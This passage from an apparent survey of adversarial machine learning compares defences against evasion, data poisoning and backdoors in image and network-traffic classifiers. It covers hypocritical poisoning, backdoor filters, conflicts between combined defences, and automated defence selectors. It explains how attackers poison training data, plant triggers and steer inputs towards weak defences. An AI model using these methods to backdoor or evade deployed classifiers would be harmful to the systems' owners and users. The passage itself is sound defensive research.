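The left side is the average loss on clean images, which the defender wants to be low. The right side is the loss that adversarial training on the poisoned images minimises. The inequality holds because each clean image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the inner maximum is taken over a set that includes the clean image. The guarantee requires the defender's budget to be at least as large as the attacker's, and it becomes looser as the defender's budget grows beyond that.

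The bound can be loose even when the budgets match. A classifier that withstands attacks on half of the poisoned images has a guaranteed clean accuracy of only 50%, though its actual clean accuracy is usually much higher.

The same group later found a way around the defence. The attack in Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, lowers robust accuracy rather than clean accuracy. The table compares it with four earlier attacks on CIFAR-10. All the attackers could change every training image by up to 8/255, and the adversarial training used the same limit.

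| Poison | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | AutoAttack accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 82.2% | 47.0% |
| DeepConfuse | 17.2% | 81.3% | 44.8% |
| Unlearnable Examples | 22.7% | 83.7% | 47.3% |
| NTGA | 11.2% | 83.0% | 45.4% |
| Adversarial Poisoning | 8.6% | 77.4% | 46.1% |
| Hypocritical perturbation (2022) | 75.9% | 88.1% | 35.4% |

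Against the four earlier attacks, adversarial training achieved nearly the same clean accuracy as it would have on unpoisoned data. The hypocritical perturbation raised clean accuracy by 6 points but lowered robust accuracy by almost 12, so a defender who measured only clean accuracy would think the training had gone unusually well. This does not contradict the 2021 theorem, which concerns only clean accuracy.

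The hypocritical perturbation makes an image easier to classify, whereas most poisoning of this kind makes it harder. It does this by strengthening the faint features that evasion attacks exploit. The artificial data set described earlier shows why this works. Each of its 10,000 weak features averages 0.03y, where y is the label, and the attacker may shift it by 0.06.

1. The poisoner moves each weak feature towards the label, so its average in the training data is 0.09y.
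2. The attack used in adversarial training moves it back by 0.06, to 0.03y. It still agrees with the label, so the network learns to rely on it.
3. At deployment the feature is back to its natural 0.03y. An evasion attack of 0.06 moves it to −0.03y, and the network gives the wrong answer.

Training with a budget of 0.09 would have reduced the poisoned feature to zero and removed any benefit from using it. Tao and colleagues prove that a training budget of 2ε, twice the attacker's, is enough for any data set. The poisoned image is within ε of the clean one, and the evasion attack moves the clean one by at most another ε, so 2ε covers both steps.

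In practice, a somewhat smaller budget worked best. On the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, training with a budget of 14/255 restored accuracy under AutoAttack to 48.6%, with 80.0% clean accuracy. The defender has to train repeatedly to find a suitable budget, and larger budgets generally lower clean accuracy.

The attacker also needs to control most of the data. Against a 20-step PGD attack, robust accuracy was 50.6% with clean training data, 50.6% when 20% of the images were poisoned, and 41.5% when 90% were. The poisoning attack is therefore a serious concern for someone who takes an entire data set from one untrusted source, but much less so for someone who collects images from many sources.

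### Why a filter does not stop evasion

Filters do worse against this poison because they delete the images they flag. If the attacker has changed every image, a filter that caught them all would leave no training data.

Even a perfect filter for poisoned data doesn't protect against evasion, because it only restores the clean data set, and ordinary networks trained on clean data have a robust accuracy of about 0%. The faint features that an evasion attack reverses come from genuine photographs, which the filter keeps.

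### Predicting whether two defences conflict

A defender worried about both poisoning and evasion will probably need more than one defence. Testing every pair by training models takes a lot of computation, particularly in an automated search over many combinations. In *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) try to predict, without training any models, which combinations will be effective. They count a combination as effective if neither defence loses much of its protection.

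The simplest rule in the earlier literature is to combine defences that act at different stages, meaning before, during or after training. Duddu and colleagues argue that this misses the reasons why defences conflict, of which they identify two:

- The earlier defence makes use of something that the later one suppresses. For example, some owners plant a harmless backdoor in a model as a watermark, to prove later that a copy is theirs. Adversarial training can suppress the watermark along with other backdoors.
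- The later defence overwrites changes that the earlier one made.

Their method, Def\Con, checks for these causes instead of looking only at the stages. They tested it on eight combinations for which published experiments gave the correct answer, and on 30 that nobody had explored, for which they ran the experiments themselves. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of effective combinations that a method identifies correctly and the share of ineffective ones. Random guessing would score 50%.

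| Test set | Def\Con | Different-stages rule |
|---|---|---|
| 8 combinations from earlier work | 90% | 40% |
| 30 new combinations | 86% | 36% |

The rule about stages did worse than guessing. Def\Con's result on the new combinations is more persuasive than its result on the eight earlier ones, because the method grew out of a survey of earlier work. Eight cases are also very few, and a single mistake among five combinations of one type could produce a score of 90%.

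A yes-or-no prediction also leaves out the settings that decide some cases. Duddu and colleagues cite one watermark that survives adversarial training because its changes are larger than the training budget. The 3 × 3 stickers survive apparently for the same reason, so whether adversarial training suppresses backdoors depends on the budget.

Their survey classes defences against evasion and poisoning as compatible, on the grounds that both suppress outliers. The two papers behind this classification build both aims into one training objective, so they are weak evidence that the defences remain compatible when a defender filters a data set and then trains on what remains.

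### Filtering first, then training adversarially

The road-sign defender could run one of the two filters on the collected images and then train adversarially on the rest. Neither cause of conflict obviously applies, because the filter does not rely on anything that adversarial training suppresses, and adversarial training does not restore the deleted images. But the filter still depends on the poison being a separable minority, and adversarial training still depends on the evasion attacker staying within the budget. The combination also requires the filter to leave too little poison to plant a backdoor.

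That last requirement is stricter than it would be with ordinary training. In the sticker experiments on CIFAR-10, poisoning 500 images (1% of the data) was enough to create a backdoor that usually worked on the robust network but seldom on the ordinary one. A filter that misses several hundred poisoned images might therefore be good enough for an ordinary network but nearly useless for a robust one.

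Weng and colleagues tested both filters on the representations of adversarially trained networks. They made the task easier than it would be in practice by giving the spectral filter the target class and by always deleting the cluster with more poison. The table shows the share of deleted CIFAR-10 images that were poisoned. The second column, calculated from the class size, shows the share expected if images of the class were deleted at random.

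| Poison as a share of all images | Deleting at random | Spectral filter | Activation clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 50.1% | 48.2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |

Both filters did no better than chance. The first row is weak evidence on its own, because both are expected to fail when poison fills half the class. But at 1% and 0.5%, the poison was a small minority and the filters still could not find it. When the model was adversarially retrained on the filtered data at 5% poison, the backdoor worked 97.1% of the time with the spectral filter and 97.5% with clustering, compared with 99.9% without a filter.

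On ImageNet, clustering cut attack success from 65.4% to 11.9%, but the new network rarely predicted the target label, with or without a trigger. Clustering had deleted so many genuine images of the target class that the network recognised only 8% of that class's clean test images, down from 38%.

This does not show that adversarial training hides poison from filters. For comparison, Weng and colleagues ran the filters on normally trained networks, where clustering found the poison perfectly at 5% and 1%, but the poisoned images in those runs also had wrong labels. Either the labels or the training method could therefore explain the difference. Separating the two would require testing correctly labelled stickers on an ordinary network and mislabelled ones on a robust network.

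The defender could avoid robust representations by filtering the data with an ordinary network and using adversarial training only for the final run. This should work well against mislabelled poison that the ordinary network learns strongly. Correctly labelled images with stickers may still get through, because an ordinary network barely learns the sticker at a poison fraction of 1%, and the spectral filter tends to miss weakly learned triggers. An attacker could exploit this by designing a trigger that the ordinary network learns too weakly for the filter to detect, but that the robust network still learns.

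Filtering with an ordinary network also takes much less training time than filtering with an adversarially trained one. Going by the CIFAR-10 timings of Shafahi and colleagues, training an ordinary network for the filter adds about 14% to the time needed for seven-step adversarial training, while training the filter network adversarially doubles it.

A spectral filter that removes 7.5% of the data should reduce accuracy under attack only slightly on average, although it may remove the unusual images that matter most. Tao and colleagues trained adversarially on clean subsets of CIFAR-10. With 80% of the images, accuracy under PGD was 49.8%, less than a point below the result with the full set. It fell to 45.0% with 40% of the images and 30.7% with 10%.

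Defenders can also look for the backdoor after adversarial training. Neural cleansing reconstructs possible triggers from the trained network, puts them on images of all classes, and fine-tunes the network until they no longer affect its predictions. When Weng and colleagues used a complicated watermark as the trigger on CIFAR-10, cleansing cut attack success from 92.7% to 1.2% on the adversarially trained network, but only from 99.7% to 39.3% on the ordinary one. The labels again differed between the two cases, so adversarial training may not explain the whole difference.

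Weng and colleagues suggest this pairing as a quick way to resist both kinds of attack. However, they report only attack success for the cleansing, and the later fine-tuning could overwrite the robustness gained from adversarial training. A defender who uses the pairing should measure robust accuracy again after cleansing.

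## How automated systems choose a defence

Researchers have automated parts of the choice between defences. A fixed rule assigns a defence to each kind of threat in advance. A learned selector uses past test results to predict which defence will work best on a given input. A search builds and tests many candidate systems so that the defender can keep the best. A rule takes almost no computation, while a search can take hundreds of training runs.

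### Fixed rules

A rule starts from what the attacker can change and what the defender has access to.

| Defence | Threat suited | Access needed | Main cost | Failure to check for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Evasion within a known norm and budget | The training process and labelled data | Several times the training computation, and some clean accuracy | Masked gradients, attacks outside the training norm, backdoors that work better than before |
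| Randomised smoothing | Evasion by small ℓ2 changes, where the defender needs a proof | Queries to a classifier that tolerates noise | Up to 100,000 runs per certified input, and some clean accuracy | Changes larger than the radius, poisoned training data |
| Spectral signatures | Backdoors whose poison is a minority of its class | The whole training set, hidden activations and the ability to retrain | A second training run and some deleted clean examples | Too low a guess of the poison fraction, weakly learned triggers |
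| Activation clustering | Backdoors whose poison forms a distinct smaller group | The same as for spectral signatures | One or two extra training runs | Clean classes that split naturally, very rare poison |

An automated system choosing a defence for a road-sign classifier should use spectral signatures or activation clustering only if outsiders can influence the training photographs. If they can change only what the camera sees, the system should choose randomised smoothing when the defender needs a proof of robustness, and adversarial training otherwise. It must also be able to reject all four defences, for example when the threat is graffiti-like stickers on a real sign, which change the image by more than the usual limits these defences assume.

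Public guidance follows a similar pattern. The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists mitigations under each attack. For evasion, it lists adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification (mathematically proving properties of a network). For backdoors, it includes cleaning the training data, reconstructing triggers and inspecting the trained model. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the US non-profit MITRE, has broader categories. Its "Model Hardening" entry includes adversarial training, and "Sanitize Training Data" covers data filters.

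ATLAS also lists measures that restrict access, such as limiting how often outsiders can query a model. These can be more effective than any defence in the table. For example, a defender who stops strangers from contributing photographs doesn't have to find the poisoned ones among their contributions later.

### Ranking the threats first

A rule is useful only once the defender knows which threat to look up. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, point out that the NIST guidelines leave this decision to the system's owner, who may know little about adversarial machine learning. Their framework automates most of it:

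1. The owner fills in a questionnaire about the system for one type of attacker, such as an employee or a customer. It asks what the model does, how easily this attacker could manipulate its inputs, and how much harm a wrong output or a leak would cause. A language model rewords the questions to fit the system.
2. FRAME compares the answers with a prepared list of attacks. The list links each attack to the conditions it needs and the kind of harm it causes.
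3. For each attack, FRAME looks up success rates that published experiments achieved under similar conditions.
4. It combines feasibility, success rate and harm into a risk score, and ranks the attacks.

The owner of the road-sign classifier would fill in the questionnaire once for a passing driver and once for a contractor who supplies photographs. Evasion should rank high for the driver, who can alter signs but not training data, and poisoning should rank high for the contractor. FRAME only ranks the threats, so the owner still has to choose a defence.

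Shapira and colleagues tested FRAME on six real applications and report that its results agreed closely with experts' judgement. This suggests that FRAME can save an expert's time, but it doesn't show that the top-ranked attacks are the ones that will happen. The success rates are another weak point. They come from experiments with different threat models, and they may be too high because researchers rarely publish attacks that fail.

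### Weighing evasion against backdoors

A ranking doesn't settle the choice when two threats are serious and the defender can use only one defence. The defender can instead compare expected losses. Suppose an attack on an undefended road-sign classifier causes a loss of 100, and each defence leaves the following part of that loss.

| Defence | Loss under evasion | Loss under a backdoor |
|---|---|---|
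| Adversarial training | 40 | 90 |
| Data filter | 95 | 20 |

Let p be the probability that an attack, if one comes, is evasion rather than a backdoor. The expected losses are

adversarial training: 40p + 90(1 − p) = 90 − 50p

data filter: 95p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 75p.

The two expected losses are equal when 125p = 70, so p = 0.56. The filter is the better choice below that value, and adversarial training is better above it. At p = 0.5, the expected loss is 57.5 with the filter and 65 with adversarial training. At p = 0.6, it is 65 with the filter and 60 with adversarial training.

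The defender can't use FRAME's risk scores as values of p. The scores already include the harm an attack would cause, so multiplying them by the losses would count that harm twice.

This calculation also assumes that the attacker's choice doesn't depend on the defence. An attacker who knows the defence and has access to both the data and the inputs will use whichever attack works better against it. The loss is then 90 with adversarial training and 95 with the filter, so adversarial training is slightly better whatever the value of p.

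A defender who can keep the choice secret does better by choosing at random. With a 60% chance of adversarial training and a 40% chance of the filter, the expected loss is 62 under either attack, so the attacker gains nothing by switching. But the attacker may be able to discover the choice by testing the deployed classifier.

### Learned selectors

A learned selector chooses a defence for each input separately. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMITE*, built one for intrusion detection, where a classifier sorts network traffic into normal traffic and several kinds of intrusion. DYNAMITE works as follows:

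1. Train an ordinary network and prepare nine defences, four of which are forms of adversarial training.
2. Apply six evasion attacks to the test records at four perturbation budgets, which produces 24 attacked data sets.
3. Run the data sets with a budget of 0.1 through all nine defences, and label each sample with its best defence.
4. Train a second model to predict this label from the sample. DYNAMITE uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees.
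5. For each new sample, run only the defence that the second model picks.

Chen and colleagues tested the selector, DYNAMITE, on the three budgets left out of its training. They measured performance by macro F1 score, which averages the F1 scores of all classes so that rare intrusions count as much as common ones. On the UNSW-NB15 data set, DYNAMITE scored 77.5%, compared with 69.6% for the best single defence. On WUSTL-IIoT, which contains traffic from a simulated industrial plant, the scores were 66.7% and 58.5%. An oracle that picks the best defence in hindsight would have scored 1.7 points higher on UNSW-NB15 and 8.5 points higher on WUSTL-IIoT.

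The same group then extended the method. Chen, Gungor and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, use nine attacks, ten defences and four data sets, and try to reduce the number of labels. Labelling one sample means running it through every defence, so SAGE labels only the samples it expects to be informative. It scores each candidate x by

S(x) = S_c(x) − S_d(x).

S_c is high when a preliminary model is unsure which defence suits the sample. S_d is high when the sample doesn't clearly belong to any cluster in the data. Both range from 0 to 1. A sample with S_c = 0.8 and S_d = 0.2 scores 0.6, while one with the same S_c that lies between all the clusters, with S_d = 1, scores −0.2. SAGE therefore gives higher scores to samples that are hard to label but clearly belong to a cluster. This fits poorly with Chen and colleagues' claim that the method selects samples from thinly covered regions, where new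 attacks would appear.

The table gives macro F1 scores averaged over the nine attacks. The nearest-match method is a simple baseline that compares a sample with the training data and uses the defence that suited the most similar pattern.

| Data set | No defence | Best single defence | Nearest match | SAGE | SAGE's gap to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 35.8% | 76.2% | 82.1% | 85.0% | 8.4 points |
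| WUSTL-IIoT | 30.2% | 59.5% | 60.7% | 61.4% | 21.9 points |
| X-IIoTID | 18.0% | 80.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% | 11.0 points |
| Edge-IIoTset | 70.6% | 79.7% | 82.1% | 82.6% | 3.8 points |

The 3.8% gap in SAGE's abstract comes from its best data set. SAGE beats the best single defence on all four data sets, by 2 to 9 points, but on three of them it beats the nearest-match method by less than 1 point. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having several defences to choose from, and little from the more elaborate selector.

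SAGE's abstract also claims an average improvement of 201% over existing defences. This figure is the average of nine percentage changes on WUSTL-IIoT. One of them is 1,800%, because the DeepFool attack reduced the best single defence to a score of 2.1%, while SAGE scored 40.5%. SAGE did worse than the best single defence on five of the other eight attacks. DYNAMITE's claimed improvement of 65.8% is also inflated by one large value, since one of the six changes behind it is 352%.

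A selector also can't do better than the defences it chooses from. Under DeepFool on Edge-IIoTset, even the oracle scored only 10.4%.

### What the selectors' scores measure

The F1 score is calculated over a set of samples, so it can't identify the best defence for a single one. In practice, both selectors may label each sample with the defence that did best against the attack that produced it. The second model would then learn to recognise attacks, and would have little basis for choosing a defence against a new one.

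The final score is an average of the defences' F1 scores, weighted by the share of samples that the selector sends to each. The definition doesn't specify which samples the F1 scores cover. If they cover the whole attacked data set, the final score doesn't measure whether the selector sent the right samples to each defence. For example, if two defences score 80% and 60% against an attack and the selector sends 70% of the samples to the better one, the final score is 74% whether it chose those samples well or at random. In one case the nearest-match method scored 99.59% and the oracle 99.51%, which could not happen if the oracle were a true upper limit on the same measure.

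The split between training and test data also makes the test easier. Both systems apply every attack to the same test records, then train the selector on the versions made with one attack budget and test it on versions made with other budgets. The selector may have been trained on a slightly different version of a test sample, which would also help the nearest-match method.

Chen and colleagues report that SAGE is up to 29 times faster than running every defence. On WUSTL-IIoT, SAGE took 0.92 milliseconds per sample, while the oracle, which runs every defence, took 26.7. But SAGE's time may cover only the choice of defence, because always using the best single defence took 2.43 milliseconds, and SAGE also has to run a defence after choosing it. Adding 2.43 milliseconds for the chosen defence would make SAGE only about eight times faster. Either way, the defender has to train and store all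 the defences beforehand.

### Searching over whole pipelines

Both selectors defend only against evasion and choose a defence after training has finished. A search can also cover defences that act on the training data. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that combines defences from different stages and measures the results. It covers evasion, poisoning, privacy, fairness, explanations of a model's decisions, and proof of ownership through watermarks or fingerprints.

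Landseer packages each defence as a self-contained program with standard inputs and outputs. A filter takes a data set and returns a data set, a training method takes a data set and returns a model, and a repair takes a model and returns a changed one. Landseer can then chain any defences whose inputs and outputs match.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose the road-sign defender has two filters, two kinds of robust training and two repairs. The defender can use neither filter, either one, or both in either order, which makes five options. The repairs also give five options. Including ordinary training, there are three ways to train, so there are 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 possible pipelines. Landseer stores each intermediate result and reuses it when the same steps recur, so the 75 pipelines need only 15 runs of the main training step.

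For each pipeline, Landseer records clean accuracy and a separate score for each kind of protection, such as robust accuracy or backdoor success rate. To find out whether a defence interferes with others, it compares each pipeline with and without that defence. It treats a change of less than 2% as negligible and one of more than 5% as severe. It then looks for the smallest combination that shows the change. For example, if robust accuracy falls when a filter, adversarial training and a repair are combined, but falls just as much without the repair, then the repair is not the cause.

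Sharma and colleagues surveyed 35 defences and integrated 11. Another 11 had no public code, and others failed to run or were designed for tabular data rather than images. The 11 integrated defences gave more than 700 combinations, which the team tested with a small residual network on CIFAR-10. Removing outliers before TRADES training greatly improved the scores for both defences, but repairing the trained network by pruning conflicted with TRADES, although adversarial training and backdoor removal after training had appeared compatible under the rules of Def\Con, the method that predicts conflicts without training.

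The result supports filtering before adversarial training, but the filter was a general outlier detector, not one of the two in the table of rules. It is also unclear how later training could improve the detection score of a filter that had already run.

Some of the measured interference may be noise. In one case, adding a fingerprinting tool to a pipeline of five defences greatly improved its robustness to evasion. The tool only checks who owns a model, so it has no obvious way to make the model more robust. Sharma and colleagues also accept deviations of up to 3% as ordinary variation when they reproduce published results, yet they start to count interference at 2%.

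Landseer leaves the final choice to the user, who must decide how much gain in robust accuracy justifies a given rise in backdoor success. One way to decide is to use the expected-loss calculation, replacing the invented losses with each pipeline's measured scores. Landseer also runs each defence with fixed settings, so it would miss a combination that works only at a different perturbation budget or deletion rate.

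### Tuning the training settings

*Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) searches over training settings instead of defences. Developers already try many learning rates, batch sizes and other settings to find the most accurate model. Mithridates adds resistance to backdoors as a second goal, so the defender doesn't have to change the training procedure.

Mithridates measures resistance by the resistance point, which is roughly the poison fraction at which a backdoor reaches half of its maximum success. The defender doesn't know which trigger an attacker will use, so Mithridates measures this point for an artificial backdoor that is especially easy to learn, a random pattern covering 5% of the input. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov argue that an attacker has no reason to plant a trigger this large, since a patch of similar size can fool an ordinary network without any poisoning. Realistic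 triggers are smaller or more complicated, so they should need more poison. The artificial backdoor's resistance point would then be a lower limit on the poison fraction an attacker needs.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Search for settings that give high accuracy on clean data.
2. Train with these settings at increasing poison fractions to find the resistance point.
3. Poison the data with the artificial backdoor at twice that fraction, and search for settings that keep accuracy high and backdoor success low.
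4. Measure the resistance point again with the new settings.

Some search tools accept only one goal. For these, Mithridates maximises

α · (accuracy) − (1 − α) · (backdoor success).

If the defender would give up 3 points of accuracy to reduce backdoor success by 100 points, α is 100/103, or about 0.97, because the two changes then cancel.

The search covers nine settings for images, including label noise, which deliberately makes some training labels unreliable, and gradient clipping, which limits how far one batch can move the weights. Settings like these discourage the network from memorising small groups of unusual examples, such as a few poisoned images.

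| Data set | Accuracy before → after | Resistance point before → after |
|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92.7% → 90.5% | 0.035% → 0.120% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | 92.8% → 91.4% | 0.031% → 0.121% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% → 86.5% | 0.006% → 0.032% |
| ImageNet | 57.9% → 54.6% | 0.004% → 0.010% |
| RTE (text) | 70.2% → 68.9% | 0.402% → 1.566% |

The resistance point rose by a factor of 2.5 to 5.3, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 3.3 points. But the numbers of images are still small. On CIFAR-10, the number the attacker needed rose from 3 to 16 for the artificial backdoor, from 97 to 294 for a single-pixel trigger, and from 9 to 33 for a strong clean-label attack. The increase helps if each contributor can supply only a few images, but hardly at all against someone who can add a thousand.

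Raising the CIFAR-10 resistance point about ninefold reduced accuracy to 74.5%, and raising it about a hundredfold reduced accuracy to 46.9%. Resistant settings also lowered accuracy on a rare class when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed 90% of the cat images from CIFAR-10, because a network that ignores small groups of images ignores genuine ones too. Accuracy on rare signs in the road-sign data could fall for the same reason.

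The two searches trained 459 models in total, which takes about 60 to 75 GPU-hours for CIFAR-10 at 8 to 10 minutes per model. A developer who already searches for accurate settings saves part of that time, since 99 of the models come from the accuracy search.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present the method as a complement to other defences, which can handle more poison. The search doesn't measure evasion. Adversarial training can make a network learn triggers more easily, so a defender who plans to use it should include it in the search instead of reusing settings found with ordinary training.

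### Gaps in coverage

None of these systems chooses among all four defences.

| System | What it chooses or ranks | Threats | Which of the four defences it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRAME | Threats to a system | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and others | None |
| DYNAMITE | A defence for each input | Evasion | Adversarial training |
| SAGE | A defence for each input | Evasion | Adversarial training |
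| Landseer | Combinations across stages | Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and others | Adversarial training |
| Mithridates | Training settings | Backdoors | None |

DYNAMITE and SAGE also include defences that add Gaussian noise, but without the majority vote of randomised smoothing.

A system that covered all four defences would have to decide whether to filter the data and how to train before it had seen any live input, but it could decide whether to apply smoothing for each input as it arrived. To choose between filtered and unfiltered training for each input, the defender would have to train and keep both models. Landseer already has stages for data, training and deployment, so its structure could accommodate all four defences, but someone would first have to package the three it lacks and supply suitable attacks.

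### How an automated choice goes wrong

The simplest failure is a wrong estimate of the threat. If the road-sign defender estimates the probability of evasion, p, at 0.7 and chooses adversarial training, but the true probability is 0.3, the expected loss is 75, compared with 42.5 for the filter. The opposite mistake adds less to the expected loss. A defender who estimates 0.3 and chooses the filter when the true value is 0.7 has an expected loss of 72.5, compared with 55 for adversarial training. With these losses, a defender who knows little about p should favour the filter, unless the attacker can see the choice and respond to it.

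A selector may also face an attack that was missing from its training data. Chen and colleagues tested this by withholding attacks when they trained SAGE. On WUSTL-IIoT, withholding DeepFool reduced the score under that attack from 36% to 1%. On Edge-IIoTset, withholding CaFA, an attack that changes traffic records only in ways that keep them valid, reduced the score under that attack from 71% to 31%. The average over all nine attacks fell by at most 5.5 points when three were missing, which Chen and colleagues take as evidence that SAGE is stable. But the average matters less than the scores under individual attacks, because a real attacker would use the attack that works.

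DYNAMITE and SAGE also rely on static tests. They generate each attacked data set once and give the same samples to every defence, so no attack adapts to the defence it faces. In 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to twelve published defences for language models and got past most of them. A defence that merely masks its gradients could do well in static tests, and the selector would then learn to send inputs to it. Before labelling any samples, a defender could check each defence with the first-order stationarity condition that Talluri describes in *AUTO-ART*. *AUTO-ART* is a single-author preprint, so the defender should confirm the details in the research it summarises.

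An adaptive attack can also reverse a choice based on expected losses. If a poisoner who knows the filter raises its loss under a backdoor from 20 to 60, the filter's expected loss becomes 60 + 35p. Adversarial training is then better once p exceeds 0.35 instead of 0.56. A defender who relied on the static test would wrongly choose the filter when p is between 0.35 and 0.56.

Finally, an attacker can target the selector itself. If s(x) is the defence that the selector picks for an input x, and f_i is the classifier protected by defence i, the attacker needs a change δ within the budget such that

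s(x + δ) = i and f_i(x + δ) ≠ y for some i.

The attacker can thus steer each input towards the defence that is weakest against it. Suppose three defences resist attack on 70%, 65% and 60% of inputs. If the attacker can steer freely, an input is safe only if all three defences hold on it. That is true of at most 60% of inputs, and could be true of none if the defences fail on different inputs. Always using the best defence would protect 70%.

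DYNAMITE's selector consists of decision trees, which have no useful gradient, but an attacker can still search for adversarial inputs by querying it. If the operator retrains the selector on live traffic, an attacker can also poison it by sending samples that train it to choose a weak defence. A realistic test would therefore attack the selector and its defences as a single classifier.
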